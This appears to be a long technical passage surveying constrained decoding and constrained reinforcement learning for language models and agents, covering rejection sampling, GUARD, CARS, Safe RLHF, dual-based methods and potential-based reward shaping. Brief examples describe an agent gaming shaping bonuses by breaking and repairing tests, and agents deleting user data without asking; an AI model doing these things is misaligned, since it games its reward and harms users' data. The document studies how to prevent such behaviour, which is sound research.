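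Developers can estimate h by having the model finish the text several times from each candidate token. In the toy bracket task, eight trial continuations per token reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.018, but required 86 extra model evaluations at each position. Looking only one token ahead added almost no computation and reduced the distance to 0.359, but on three JSON formats it produced a larger distance than plain masking.

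A program can also train a second model to predict V, but small errors in its predictions can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a policy that picks *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at every step, and a constraint that forbids *c*. The projection picks *a* and *b* equally often. If the estimate of V is 10% too high whenever the latest token is *a*, the resulting policy picks *a* 52.4% of the time. Its total variation distance from the projection is about 0.19 over 100 tokens and about 0.55 over 1,000. Masking *c* would give the exact projection here because *a* and *b* are equally safe, so using a slightly wrong estimate of V can be worse than using none.

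Their remedy is to let the program delete tokens as well as add them. It moves randomly up and down the tree of partial texts, with probabilities that depend on the reference policy and the estimated V. In the long run, the complete texts it reaches appear in the correct proportions, even if the estimates for partial texts are wrong. When no trained estimate was available, the method also produced more coherent text than masking. However, it has to generate extra tokens because it deletes some of the ones it writes.

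### Why training alone falls short

Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model the right next-token probabilities without an explicit estimate of h, but as Kim and colleagues observe, it can't enforce a hard constraint by itself. A language model converts scores into probabilities using softmax, which gives every token a positive probability, so every output that was possible before fine-tuning remains possible afterward, though perhaps extremely unlikely. Training only on acceptable texts is also an inefficient way to teach a ban, because the training data contains no examples of what to avoid.

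They also prove that sometimes no efficient model that writes one token at a time can produce the projection, even if it can assign zero probabilities. The proof assumes that P differs from NP, a widely held conjecture that was still open in late 2026. Roughly, this means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

The proof uses a reference policy that writes a logic puzzle, an instance of 3SAT, followed by a guess at its solution. The constraint accepts the text only if the guess is correct, which a program can check quickly. The projection therefore writes only puzzles that have a solution. If an efficient token-by-token model matched the projection, anyone could quickly test whether a puzzle has a solution by checking whether the model gives that puzzle a probability above zero. Such a test for 3SAT would imply that P equals NP.

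The theorem doesn't show that ordinary constraints, such as asking before deleting, are this hard. It also rules out only an exact match, so a trained model may still come close. The puzzle case is hard because the model must decide whether a solution exists before writing one. A program that checks the text only once it is complete avoids this problem.

### Training first, then discarding failures

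Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the reference policy until one satisfies the constraint. The accepted output is an exact sample from the projection, but the average number of outputs drawn is 1/h(∅), which grows exponentially with the divergence.

Checking each token as the model writes it can take far less computation. Suppose that each of 30 tokens has a 50% chance of being forbidden, whatever came before. Rejecting whole outputs takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, drafts on average. Redrawing only the forbidden tokens takes about 60 token draws, and it is exact here because the chance of complying later is the same after every allowed token. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a gap this large is possible in general, but when that chance differs between allowed tokens, checking each token needs the true V to remain exact.

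Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection in a method called GUARD. They first train a policy π to approximate the projection p, and then discard any of its outputs that break the rule. Let π(E) be the share of drafts that pass and π_E the distribution of those drafts. By the Pythagorean identity,

KL(p||π) = KL(p||π_E) + log( 1/π(E) )

The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after rejection. The second is the logarithm of the average number of drafts per accepted output. Reducing the divergence on the left therefore puts a tighter limit on both.

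In the example with A and B, suppose a trained policy produces an acceptable output beginning with A 12% of the time, an acceptable output beginning with B 68% of the time, and the forbidden token in the remaining 20%. After rejection, 15% of the outputs begin with A, close to the ideal 10%. The distortion of 0.011 nats and the rejection term of 0.223 nats add up to the trained policy's 0.234 nats. Each answer takes 1.25 drafts on average, compared with 2 from the reference policy.

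GUARD's training uses the distributional policy gradient described earlier. To avoid a slow start, the first samples come from a model with a prompt that asks it to satisfy the constraint. Kim and colleagues tested the method on two constraints that the original models rarely satisfied:

| Constraint | Original model | Drafts that pass before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-token text must contain "amazing" | Gemma-2B | 0.0023 | 0.416 |
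| A story with a sad opening must have a very happy last sentence | GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories | 0.005 | 0.306 |

The average number of drafts per accepted text fell from 435 to 2.4 for the first constraint and from 200 to 3.3 for the second. Training took up to 800,000 samples for the first and 1.5 million for the second, so the method makes sense only for a constraint that will apply to many outputs.

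Prompting for the word "amazing" and then discarding failures also gave a high pass rate, without any training. But the accepted texts were less varied than the projection's and tended to use the word near the beginning. The trained policy's texts were almost as varied as the projection's. All of these methods satisfied the rule every time, so measuring compliance alone would not have revealed these differences.

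### Learning from rejected drafts

Plain rejection sampling discards failed drafts without using them. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes CARS, a sampler that uses earlier failures to guide later draws. It requires a checker that can identify which next tokens make a valid ending impossible. After each draft, CARS runs this check at every position and records all the tokens ruled out, including ones the model didn't choose. It then draws the next token using the ratio rule, with h replaced by the probability of avoiding everything ruled out so far.

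In the example with A and B, the program starts by treating every beginning as safe. When a draft begins with A, the program finds the forbidden token after it and lowers its estimate for A to 0.1 and for the empty text to 0.55. The next draft has a 9% chance of beginning with A and a 91% chance of complying. Once a draft has also begun with B, both estimates are exact and every later draft complies.

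The accepted outputs follow the projection from the first draft on, because the outputs that the program has not yet ruled out always keep their original proportions, and rejection removes any invalid ones that remain.

Parys and colleagues compared CARS with plain rejection and with an older adaptive method that remembers only the failures it has actually generated. The table shows how many drafts Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, needed in two of their tests:

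| Task | Plain rejection | Older adaptive method | CARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 valid molecules | 793 | 220 | 183 |
| One valid database query | 2.06 | 1.39 | 1.11 |

In a third test, CARS needed 440 drafts to produce 100 valid XML files for finding software bugs. The other two methods failed to produce 100 within the limit of 2,000 drafts.

The database test also shows that distortion can affect quality. Masking produced queries that returned the right answer 52.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for CARS and 57.6% for plain rejection. CARS and plain rejection sample from the same distribution, so the theory predicts their similar scores.

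CARS works poorly when violations can be detected only late in the text. If a rule requires a particular token at position 20, each failed draft rules out just one of a huge number of possible beginnings. In one of the bug-finding tests, none of the exact methods could produce 100 valid files with the Qwen models.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, apply rejection to single tokens. Full masking may have to check more than 100,000 tokens at each step. Their program draws a token and checks it, and if the token is invalid, rules it out and draws again. This typically takes two or three checks per step. On a pattern-matching test, the method was about 50 times faster than full masking, but it samples from the same distribution and so has the same distortion.

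To correct the distortion, they write several drafts in parallel and, at every step, multiply each draft's weight by an estimate of the share of probability that falls on allowed tokens. Drafts with low weights tend to drop out and be replaced by copies of drafts with higher weights. In the example, half the drafts begin with A and get a weight of 0.1, and the other half begin with B and get 0.9. Choosing among many drafts in proportion to these weights restores the projection's 10% for A. With few drafts, the correction is approximate.

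With five drafts, the correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 90.3% on JSON documents and from 18.0% to 52.8% on translating a goal into a planning language. It did not change the quality of generated molecules, for which the checker could already detect every dead end. The time per JSON document rose from 3.8 to 10.5 seconds.

### Agents in uncertain environments

All of these methods assume that the policy generates the whole output. An agent's run also includes events the agent doesn't generate, such as command results and user replies. Tilting the probabilities of whole runs would change the probabilities of these events too, but a developer can change only the agent's choices.

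Let s be the state (everything that has happened so far), a the agent's next action and s′ the state that follows. The probability of a run under the reference policy is the product of the agent's action probabilities, π_ref(a|s), and the environment's probabilities, P(s′|s,a). Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows what happens when the tilt applies to this whole product. With a divergence price of β, the value of an action becomes

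Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E_{s′}[ exp( V(s′)/β ) ]

where r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of the next state. One very good outcome can dominate this average even if it is unlikely. The resulting policy takes excessive risks because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also explains, the formula assumes that the agent can influence its luck.

The correction is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and work backward from the end of the run. At the last step, the agent faces the standard fine-tuning objective for a single choice. The best policy is the reference policy tilted by exp(r/β), and the objective's maximum, V(s), is β times the logarithm of the normalizer. One step earlier, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the average V of the states it may lead to. Repeating the argument at every step gives

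Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E_{s′}[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s,a)/β )

π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( ( Q(s,a) − V(s) )/β )

This is the soft Bellman recursion, which takes an ordinary average over the environment's responses and tilts only the probabilities of the agent's actions. Levine's version starts from a uniform distribution over actions, but adding β log π_ref(a|s) to the reward gives the form above. The solution is itself an I-projection, because it is the nearest distribution to the tilted one among all distributions over runs that keep the environment's true probabilities.

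The two formulas for Q are identical when each action has only one possible result. This holds for ordinary text generation, because adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text. The recursion is then another way of writing the next-token rule, with β times the log of the average weight as the value of each partial text.

A lottery shows how much the two formulas can differ. Suppose an agent can choose either a sure reward of 1 or a ticket that gives a reward of 10 with probability 1% and nothing otherwise. The ticket's average reward is 0.1. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β is 1.

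| | Tilting whole runs | Tilting only actions |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the ticket, Q | 5.40 | 0.10 |
| Chance of buying it | 98.8% | 28.9% |
| Chance of winning under the tilted distribution | 99.6% | 1% |
| Actual average reward | 0.11 | 0.74 |

The reference policy's average reward is 0.55, so tilting whole runs makes the agent worse than it was before training.

For a hard constraint, the same mistake can make a correction seem to require almost no divergence while barely reducing the risk. Suppose an agent runs a risky script half the time, and the script has a 1% chance of wiping the user's data, so 0.5% of runs end in data loss. Conditioning whole runs on no data loss requires a divergence of only 0.005 nats, but the agent still runs the script 49.7% of the time in the resulting distribution. If the developer trains the agent to choose actions at those rates, the real script will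 still wipe the data in about 0.5% of runs. To satisfy the constraint, the agent must never run the script, which requires a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Fine-tuning an agent on runs selected for their good outcomes has the same flaw, since the selected runs include reckless choices that happened to turn out well. Reinforcement learning that samples from the real environment and maximizes average reward avoids this flaw because it also counts the unlucky runs. Levine shows that the corrected objective gives almost the same training step as an ordinary policy gradient, plus a term for the divergence.

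Rejecting complete runs is also less useful for agents than for text. A program can discard a bad draft before anyone reads it, but discarding a run doesn't restore files that the agent has deleted. Rejection works only if the run takes place in a test environment whose results carry over exactly to the real one. Otherwise, the developer has to change the probability of the risky action. If one accident per 1,000 runs is acceptable, the agent in the example can run the script 10% of the time, and the divergence falls from 0.69 to 0.37 nats.

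## Constrained reinforcement learning and its dual

A limit of one accident per 1,000 runs is a bound on an average cost. Reinforcement learning has a standard framework for such bounds, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward and the probabilities of the environment's responses. The constrained version adds a cost, c, and a limit, τ, on its expected total. With the usual KL penalty, the developer's problem is to maximize

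E_π[r] − β KL( π || π_ref ) subject to E_π[c] ≤ τ

For the agent with the risky script, c is 1 if a run wipes the user's data and 0 otherwise, and τ is 0.001. For a chatbot, c is usually the score from a cost model, a network trained on human judgments of which of two answers is more harmful.

Attaching a multiplier to the limit gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E_π[r] − β KL( π || π_ref ) − λ ( E_π[c] − τ )

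For a fixed λ, maximizing L over policies is ordinary fine-tuning with the reward r − λc. λ is measured in reward per unit of cost, so it equals β times the multiplier in earlier sections. If the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent runs the script, cutting the script's use from 50% to 10% requires λ = 220β. With β = 0.1, one accident counts as much as 22 units of reward.

### Fixed penalties and explicit limits

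A developer could replace the limit with a penalty and pick its weight λ by hand. The right λ gives exactly the constrained optimum, but it depends on the reward, the prompts and β, and a small error can change the policy a great deal. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example with two possible outputs. Output A has a reward of 1 and output B has a reward of 0. The policy may produce A at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference policy produces it, and β is 0.05. The correct λ is 1. With λ = 0.9, the best policy produces A 76% of the time, and with λ = 1.1, only 5.5%.

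Without the KL penalty, no fixed λ would single out the 30% mixture. The best policy would always choose A if λ were below 1 and always choose B if it were above 1, and at exactly 1 every mixture would be equally good. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) warns against this "scalarization fallacy" of replacing a constraint with a fixed weight. The KL penalty makes the best policy for each λ unique, but the developer still has to find λ.

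### Training the policy and the multiplier together

Primal-dual training searches for λ while the policy learns. After each batch of outputs, the program updates the policy to improve r − λc. It then raises λ if the average cost is above τ and lowers it if the average cost is below τ, but never below zero.

Dai and colleagues brought this approach to language models in 2023 with Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and a cost model on separate judgments of harm. Wachi and colleagues say that it is more complex and less stable than standard fine-tuning with a reward model, and that it often leads to harmless but unhelpful answers.

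Earlier work on robot control limited each update instead. Constrained Policy Optimization (2017) chooses the step that most improves the reward while keeping the estimated cost within its limit and the new policy within a small KL divergence of the current one. A 2020 variant first takes the step that most improves the reward, then projects the result onto the set of policies that meet the cost limit. Both methods measure divergence from the current policy, so many small steps can add up to a large change from π_ref.

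Primal-dual training can oscillate because λ responds to violations that have already happened. By the time the policy complies, λ may be too high, which makes the policy overcautious. λ then falls too far, and the violations return. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a class of problems that have no KL penalty. In the simplest case, with one policy parameter, one multiplier and a step size of 0.1, each update increases the pair's distance from the solution by about 0.5%, so after 1,000 updates it is about 145 times as far away as at the start. The average over all updates may still converge, but developers normally release the last model.

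They address this by predicting the next gradient. If g is the current gradient and g′ the previous one, an optimistic update uses 2g − g′, on the assumption that the latest change will continue. In the same simple case, the distance to the solution now shrinks by about 0.5% per update, so after 1,000 updates the pair is about 160 times closer than at the start. When the policy can be any distribution, Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier of their optimistic method converge to the optimum at a geometric rate. For neural networks, they prove convergence only to a neighborhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each update.

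With step sizes of 0.6, optimistic updates converged in the problem with outputs A and B, but plain updates did not. However, the KL penalty damps the oscillation, and a linear approximation near the solution suggests that plain updates would also converge if the step size for λ were below about 0.24. The instability is therefore partly due to the choice of step size.

The same caution applies to their test on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues chose step sizes large enough to make plain primal-dual training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher on both reward and safety. This shows that it tolerates poor settings better, but not that it beats a well-tuned plain version. The implementation also differed from the algorithm in the proof. It applied the correction only to λ and trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO),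 a common method that limits the size of each update.

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids alternating updates by using logarithmic barriers, which are penalties that rise steeply as the policy approaches a limit.

### Solving for the multiplier first

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, find λ before training the policy. They use a safety score, g, which is a cost with its sign reversed, and require the policy's average score to exceed the reference policy's by a margin, b. A score learned from comparisons between answers to the same prompt can have an arbitrary offset for each prompt, which would distort an absolute threshold but cancels out of the margin.

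Let h be an output's surplus over the requirement:

h(x,y) = g(x,y) − E_ref[g] − b

The constraint is that the average of h must be at least zero, so for a fixed λ the reward becomes r + λh. The best policy, π_λ, is the reference policy tilted by exp( (r + λh)/β ). By the projection identity, the maximum of the Lagrangian on each prompt is β times the logarithm of the tilt's normalizer. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

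D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( ( r(x,y) + λh(x,y) )/β ) ] ]

This formula no longer contains the policy in training, only an average over outputs of the reference policy, which the developer already has. The correct λ minimizes D over λ ≥ 0.

The slope of D at λ is the average surplus under π_λ. If the slope is negative, the policy falls short of the requirement and λ must rise. If the minimum is at a positive λ, the slope there is zero and the policy meets the requirement exactly. If the slope at λ = 0 is positive, the unconstrained optimum complies and needs no correction. The curvature of D is the variance of the safety score under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β. A variance can't be negative, so D is convex.

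In the problem with outputs A and B, D is 0.94 at λ = 0, 0.30 at λ = 1 and 0.58 at λ = 2. The minimum, 0.30, is the value of the constrained problem. The solution is the reference policy, which has an average reward of 0.30 and zero divergence.

The method requires strict feasibility: at least one policy must do better than the constraint requires. Otherwise the best λ may be infinite, as with the agent that had to ask the maximum number of questions in every run. Wachi and colleagues note that a policy refusing anything doubtful usually meets this condition, and they use such a policy to bound λ. If it exceeds the requirement by 2 points and its objective is 3 units below the constrained optimum, λ is at most 3/2.

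The full procedure has four steps:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt with the reference policy.
2. Score every response for reward and safety.
3. Minimize the sample version of D to find λ.
4. Train the policy once on the reward r + λg.

The developer can reuse the scores to find λ for other margins or other values of β. For the last step, Huang and colleagues use direct preference optimization (DPO), a supervised method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They label each pair at random, but the response with the higher combined score is more likely to be labeled better.

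### How well the predictions held

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7b-reproduced, a 7-billion-parameter model, with β = 0.1. They drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, predicted the safety gain for eight values of λ, and then trained a model with each value. The table compares the predictions with 95% confidence intervals for the gains on test prompts.

| λ | Predicted safety gain | Measured safety gain |
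|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, one of them at its edge. In the other two cases, λ = 0.50 and λ = 0.90, the trained model was slightly safer than predicted. The penalty was too weak at λ = 0.10, where training for helpfulness made the model less safe than before. The same safety model produced the predictions and the measurements, so the test supports the optimization method but not the accuracy of the safety scores.

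Estimates of λ stabilized with about 600 prompts, but they were too high when each prompt had fewer than about 100 responses, especially for large margins. A small batch contains few very safe responses, so reweighting it underestimates how much safety a given λ will achieve.

Training took about 15 hours per model on one GPU. Huang and colleagues compare this with 20 hours on a faster GPU for an earlier primal-dual method, although the two experiments differed in other ways. They also give a version for developers who have human comparisons but no scoring models. It trains one model for helpfulness and another for safety, then scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio of each model's probability for it to the reference policy's. This version did slightly worse, mainly because those ratios were imperfect measures of helpfulness and safety.

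### Applying reward and safety one after the other

The constrained policy combines two tilts, and exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b), so a developer can apply them separately:

π_ref(y|x) exp( ( r + λg )/β ) = [ π_ref(y|x) exp( r/β ) ] exp( λg/β )

The expression in brackets is the unconstrained optimum, π*, before normalization. Training π_ref on the reward and then training the result on safety therefore gives the same policy as training on both together. In the safety stage, the reference policy is π* and the coefficient on the divergence penalty is β/λ.

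Suppose a coding agent's reference policy asks for confirmation 90% of the time, or at odds of 9 to 1. Training on the reward divides the odds by 9, so the agent asks half the time. A safety tilt then multiplies the odds by 9 and restores the 90%. If the safety tilt comes first, it raises the odds to 81 to 1, or 98.8%, and training on the reward then brings them back to 9 to 1.

Wachi and colleagues use this result in a method called SACPO. Each stage can use its own dataset and training algorithm, so a developer can add a safety stage to an existing helpful model. In their tests on Alpaca-7B, SACPO produced more helpful and less harmful models than Safe RLHF. The equivalence holds for the KL penalty used here but not for other divergences in general, and it assumes that each stage reaches its exact optimum. It also doesn't supply λ, so the developer has to estimate it or try several values.

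### Using the multiplier without training

Once λ is known, a developer can also leave the model unchanged and use r − λc to choose among its outputs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) call this LARA in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. With one cost limit, the slope of the dual function is τ minus the average cost under the tilted policy. This slope never decreases as λ rises, so a binary search finds λ quickly.

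The error in λ provably shrinks as the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt grow, but the constant in the bound for responses grows exponentially with 1/β. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, λ at most 1 and β = 0.1, the constant is about 10³⁴. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for a realistic sample, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

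The main experiments used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. On two models with 3 billion parameters, a λ below the calibrated value broke the cost limit, and a higher one met it but made the answers less helpful. A third model, with 8 billion parameters, also met the limit at its calibrated λ. Chittepu and colleagues present best-of-N sampling as the theoretically exact case. But always keeping the highest-scoring response doesn't sample from the tilted policy, which sometimes chooses a lower-scoring one, so the close match with the limit is partly an empirical finding.

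On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, best-of-N with the calibrated λ of 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, so best-of-N avoided training but gave somewhat worse answers and required N drafts for each one.

Changing λ made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so Chittepu and colleagues think this judge merged the two into a general impression of quality. Another possible explanation is that the selected answers improved mainly in ways the scoring models measure.

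They also used r − λc to guide the choice of each token. The results were less helpful than the original model's when partial answers were scored with a model for complete answers, or with one based on the assumption that a partial answer has the same label as the complete answer. The best token-level method predicted the future reward of each partial answer, much as the exact next-token rule requires.

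### When the network can't match the formula

The closed-form dual assumes that a policy can be any distribution over outputs. The parametrization gap is the difference between the ideal policy and the best one a neural network can represent. This gap affects both the choice of λ and the final quality.

In an earlier example, an agent under π* asked before 80% of document deletions and 20% of temporary-file deletions. A shared multiplier of 1.25, in the earlier units, brought the average back to 70%. Now suppose the network can use only one confirmation rate for both kinds of file. Training it with the same multiplier gives a rate of 78%, and reaching 70% requires a multiplier of 0.85. At low rates, the same limitation can leave a network below its target, for example at 22% when the target is 30%.

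In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) address this problem by alternating between training the network for a given λ and adjusting λ. They show that one-shot methods don't reach the optimum among the policies a network can represent, and prove that their method finds the optimal constrained policy up to a parametrization gap. Each adjustment of λ requires more training, which Huang and colleagues set out to avoid.

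Huang and colleagues' predictions were mostly accurate, so the gap appears to have been modest for their model and single constraint. A reasonable compromise is to solve for λ offline, train once, measure the constrained quantity, and retrain only if it is too far from the limit. Repeatedly adjusting λ may still fail to find the best policy, because the set of policies a network can represent generally isn't convex and the constrained optimum may not be the best policy for any single λ.

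### Harm concentrated on a few prompts

An average limit can hold while a policy is extremely harmful on a small share of prompts. Suppose a reference policy deletes data without asking in 1% of runs, whatever the prompt. On 0.5% of prompts, which ask the agent to free up disk space quickly, deleting without asking earns an extra unit of reward. On the rest, it makes no difference to the reward. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 1%, the results are as follows:

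| Policy | Ordinary prompts | Disk-space prompts | Average | Divergence from π* in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimum | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.5% | 0 |
| Average at most 1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0.0015 |
| Each prompt at most 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.026 |

The average limit barely changes the dangerous behavior, because the policy can meet it with much less divergence by halving a rate that was already low. The shared λ is 0.07 units of reward, far too small to offset a gain of 1. A limit on each prompt sets λ to 1 on the disk-space prompts and 0 on the others, and requires about 18 times as much divergence on average.

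This policy is the exact optimum under the average limit, so better optimization wouldn't help. Testing might also miss the problem, since a set of 1,000 prompts would include only about five requests of this kind.

Researchers have also proposed limits on the tail of the cost distribution. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 0.1% of runs. Suppose one agent destroys a single file in 1% of runs and another destroys 100 files in 0.01% of runs. Both destroy 0.01 files per run on average, but in the worst 0.1% of runs the first agent destroys an average of 1 file and the second an average of 10.

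*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and compares entire cost distributions. Its method, RAD, aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means the new policy should be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given cost level. Developers can also give more weight to the highest costs. In the paper's experiments, RAD produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, including on a different set of test prompts, and remained competitive in helpfulness.

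The constraint in RAD is weaker than dominance, however. If Q(u) is the cost at quantile u of a policy's outputs, RAD requires

∫ max( 0, Q_ref(u) − Q_π(u) ) du ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement. The formula counts every quantile where the new policy is less costly but ignores those where it is more costly. A policy that lowered the cost by 1 in the best 99% of the distribution and raised it by 100 in the worst 1% would score 0.99, even though its average cost had risen by 0.01.

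Tail limits also don't solve the disk-space problem, because RAD, like a CVaR limit on all runs, pools costs across prompts. Both constrained policies in the table delete data without asking in 1% of all runs. If every deletion has the same cost, their pooled cost distributions are identical, so no tail measure can distinguish them. Tail limits control how severe the worst outcomes are, but controlling where harm is concentrated takes per-prompt limits.

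Per-prompt limits are harder to enforce because each prompt needs its own λ. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), which studies constraints at inference time, notes that searching for λ iteratively takes too much computation while a model is answering.

A practical compromise is to set a separate average limit for each category of prompt. The dual function of Huang and colleagues allows several constraints, so each category can have its own λ, although their experiments used only one constraint. With a separate limit of 1% for disk-space requests, λ for that category would be 1, as under the per-prompt limit. But the developer would have to identify the category in advance and collect enough examples to estimate its cost.

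## Reward shaping and corrections that hold an event's probability fixed

Subtracting λ times a cost from the reward is one way to change a policy. Researchers use "reward shaping" to mean two different kinds of changes to the reward. One gives a model earlier feedback without changing which policy is best. The other deliberately changes which policy is best, for instance so that an event keeps its old probability while the model learns to earn more reward.

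### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

A coding agent rewarded only if its finished code passes every test may take hundreds of steps without feedback, so a developer might add a bonus each time a test starts to pass. The agent could then collect bonuses forever by breaking and repairing the same test. Grześ (2017) recounts in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that early users of reward shaping ran into this problem. If agents got a bonus for reaching one part of the environment but no penalty for leaving it, they could gain more reward by returning there repeatedly.

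Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The developer chooses a potential Φ(s), which assigns a number to every state s, such as the share of tests that currently pass. A step from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that shrinks the value of each later reward. Adding F never changes the optimal policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change can make the resulting policy suboptimal unless the developer knows more about the environment. With γ = 1, breaking a test now loses exactly what repairing it earns.

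The proof relies on a cancellation. Over a run that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, the extra rewards add up to

Σ_t γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Φ(s₀) is the same for every run from a given prompt, so it can't affect the choice of policy.

The final state's potential, Φ(s_N), can change which policy is optimal if runs end in different states. In an example from Grześ, one final state gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while another gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. The shaped rewards for entering them are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.10. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends fixes this. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the same condition for language-model agents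 and adds that the γ in F must match the one that discounts the original reward. Any other constant final potential also works if γ = 1. With a smaller γ, a nonzero constant leaves a term that depends on the length of the run, so the agent could gain by ending the run earlier or later.

Shaping leaves the KL-regularized optimum unchanged too. When γ = 1 and the final potential is c for every output, shaping adds c − Φ(s₀) to every output's total reward. This multiplies every weight exp(r/β) by the same factor, which cancels in normalization. The result also holds for training with a divergence penalty at each token because, as *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes, those penalties add up to the penalty on whole outputs when there is no discounting.

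*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) proves the result for discounted rewards and random environments. Shaping lowers both the action value Q(s,a) and the state value V(s) by Φ(s), so the policy, which depends only on their difference, doesn't change. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has a similar proof and points out that regularized policies are sensitive to the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward doesn't affect an ordinary optimal policy, but it has the same effect on a regularized one as halving β.

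For whole outputs, the converse is equally short. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* gives

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

so two rewards with the same optimum can differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. An addition that raises the rate of confirmation requests must therefore give different totals to different finished outputs, which shaping with a constant final potential never does. Comparisons between complete answers can't detect such shaping either. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that rewards that differ only by a potential imply the same preferences.

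Shaping can change the speed of learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial action-value estimates include the potential, so a good potential speeds up learning. *Length Value Model* (2026) applies shaping to text with a potential based on predicted length, which gives feedback at each token without rewarding short answers as such. The paper cautions that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes during training.

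Other methods give up this guarantee in order to change behavior. *SHAPE* (2026), a method for training models to reason, varies the discount with the length of each segment of reasoning, so the potentials don't cancel exactly. It reports better results with fewer tokens. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) keeps the final potential for failed runs, so an agent gets partial credit for progress. Such changes can also be accidental. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which runs an agent prefers, and a bonus at every step can favor longer runs.

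### A reward that keeps an event at its old rate

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes how to keep a model from collapsing onto a few outputs by making preservation of its original distribution part of the reward. The KL penalty does this only for the distribution as a whole, but another reward term can preserve the probability of a single event. The formula for that term follows in a few lines from the formula for π*, though it doesn't seem to have been published separately.

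Divide the possible outputs for a prompt into non-overlapping blocks, such as those with a confirmation request and those without. Let q_b be the reference policy's probability of block b, and let Z_b be the average weight in that block:

Z_b = E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp( r(y)/β ) | y in b ]

Training on r alone changes the probability of block b from q_b to q_b Z_b / Σ_c q_c Z_c, so blocks with an above-average Z_b grow and the others shrink. Now replace the reward with

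r′(y) = r(y) − β log Z_b for every y in block b

The new weight of an output is exp(r/β)/Z_b, which has an average of 1 in every block. The overall normalizer is therefore also 1, and the optimal policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z_b

Adding up the outputs in block b gives q_b × 1, so every block has its reference probability again. Within a block, Z_b is the same for all outputs, so they keep the relative probabilities they have under π*. This is Jeffrey's rule applied to π*, and by the projection identity the objective falls by

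β KL(old block probabilities || unconstrained block probabilities) = β [ log Σ_b q_b Z_b − Σ_b q_b log Z_b ]

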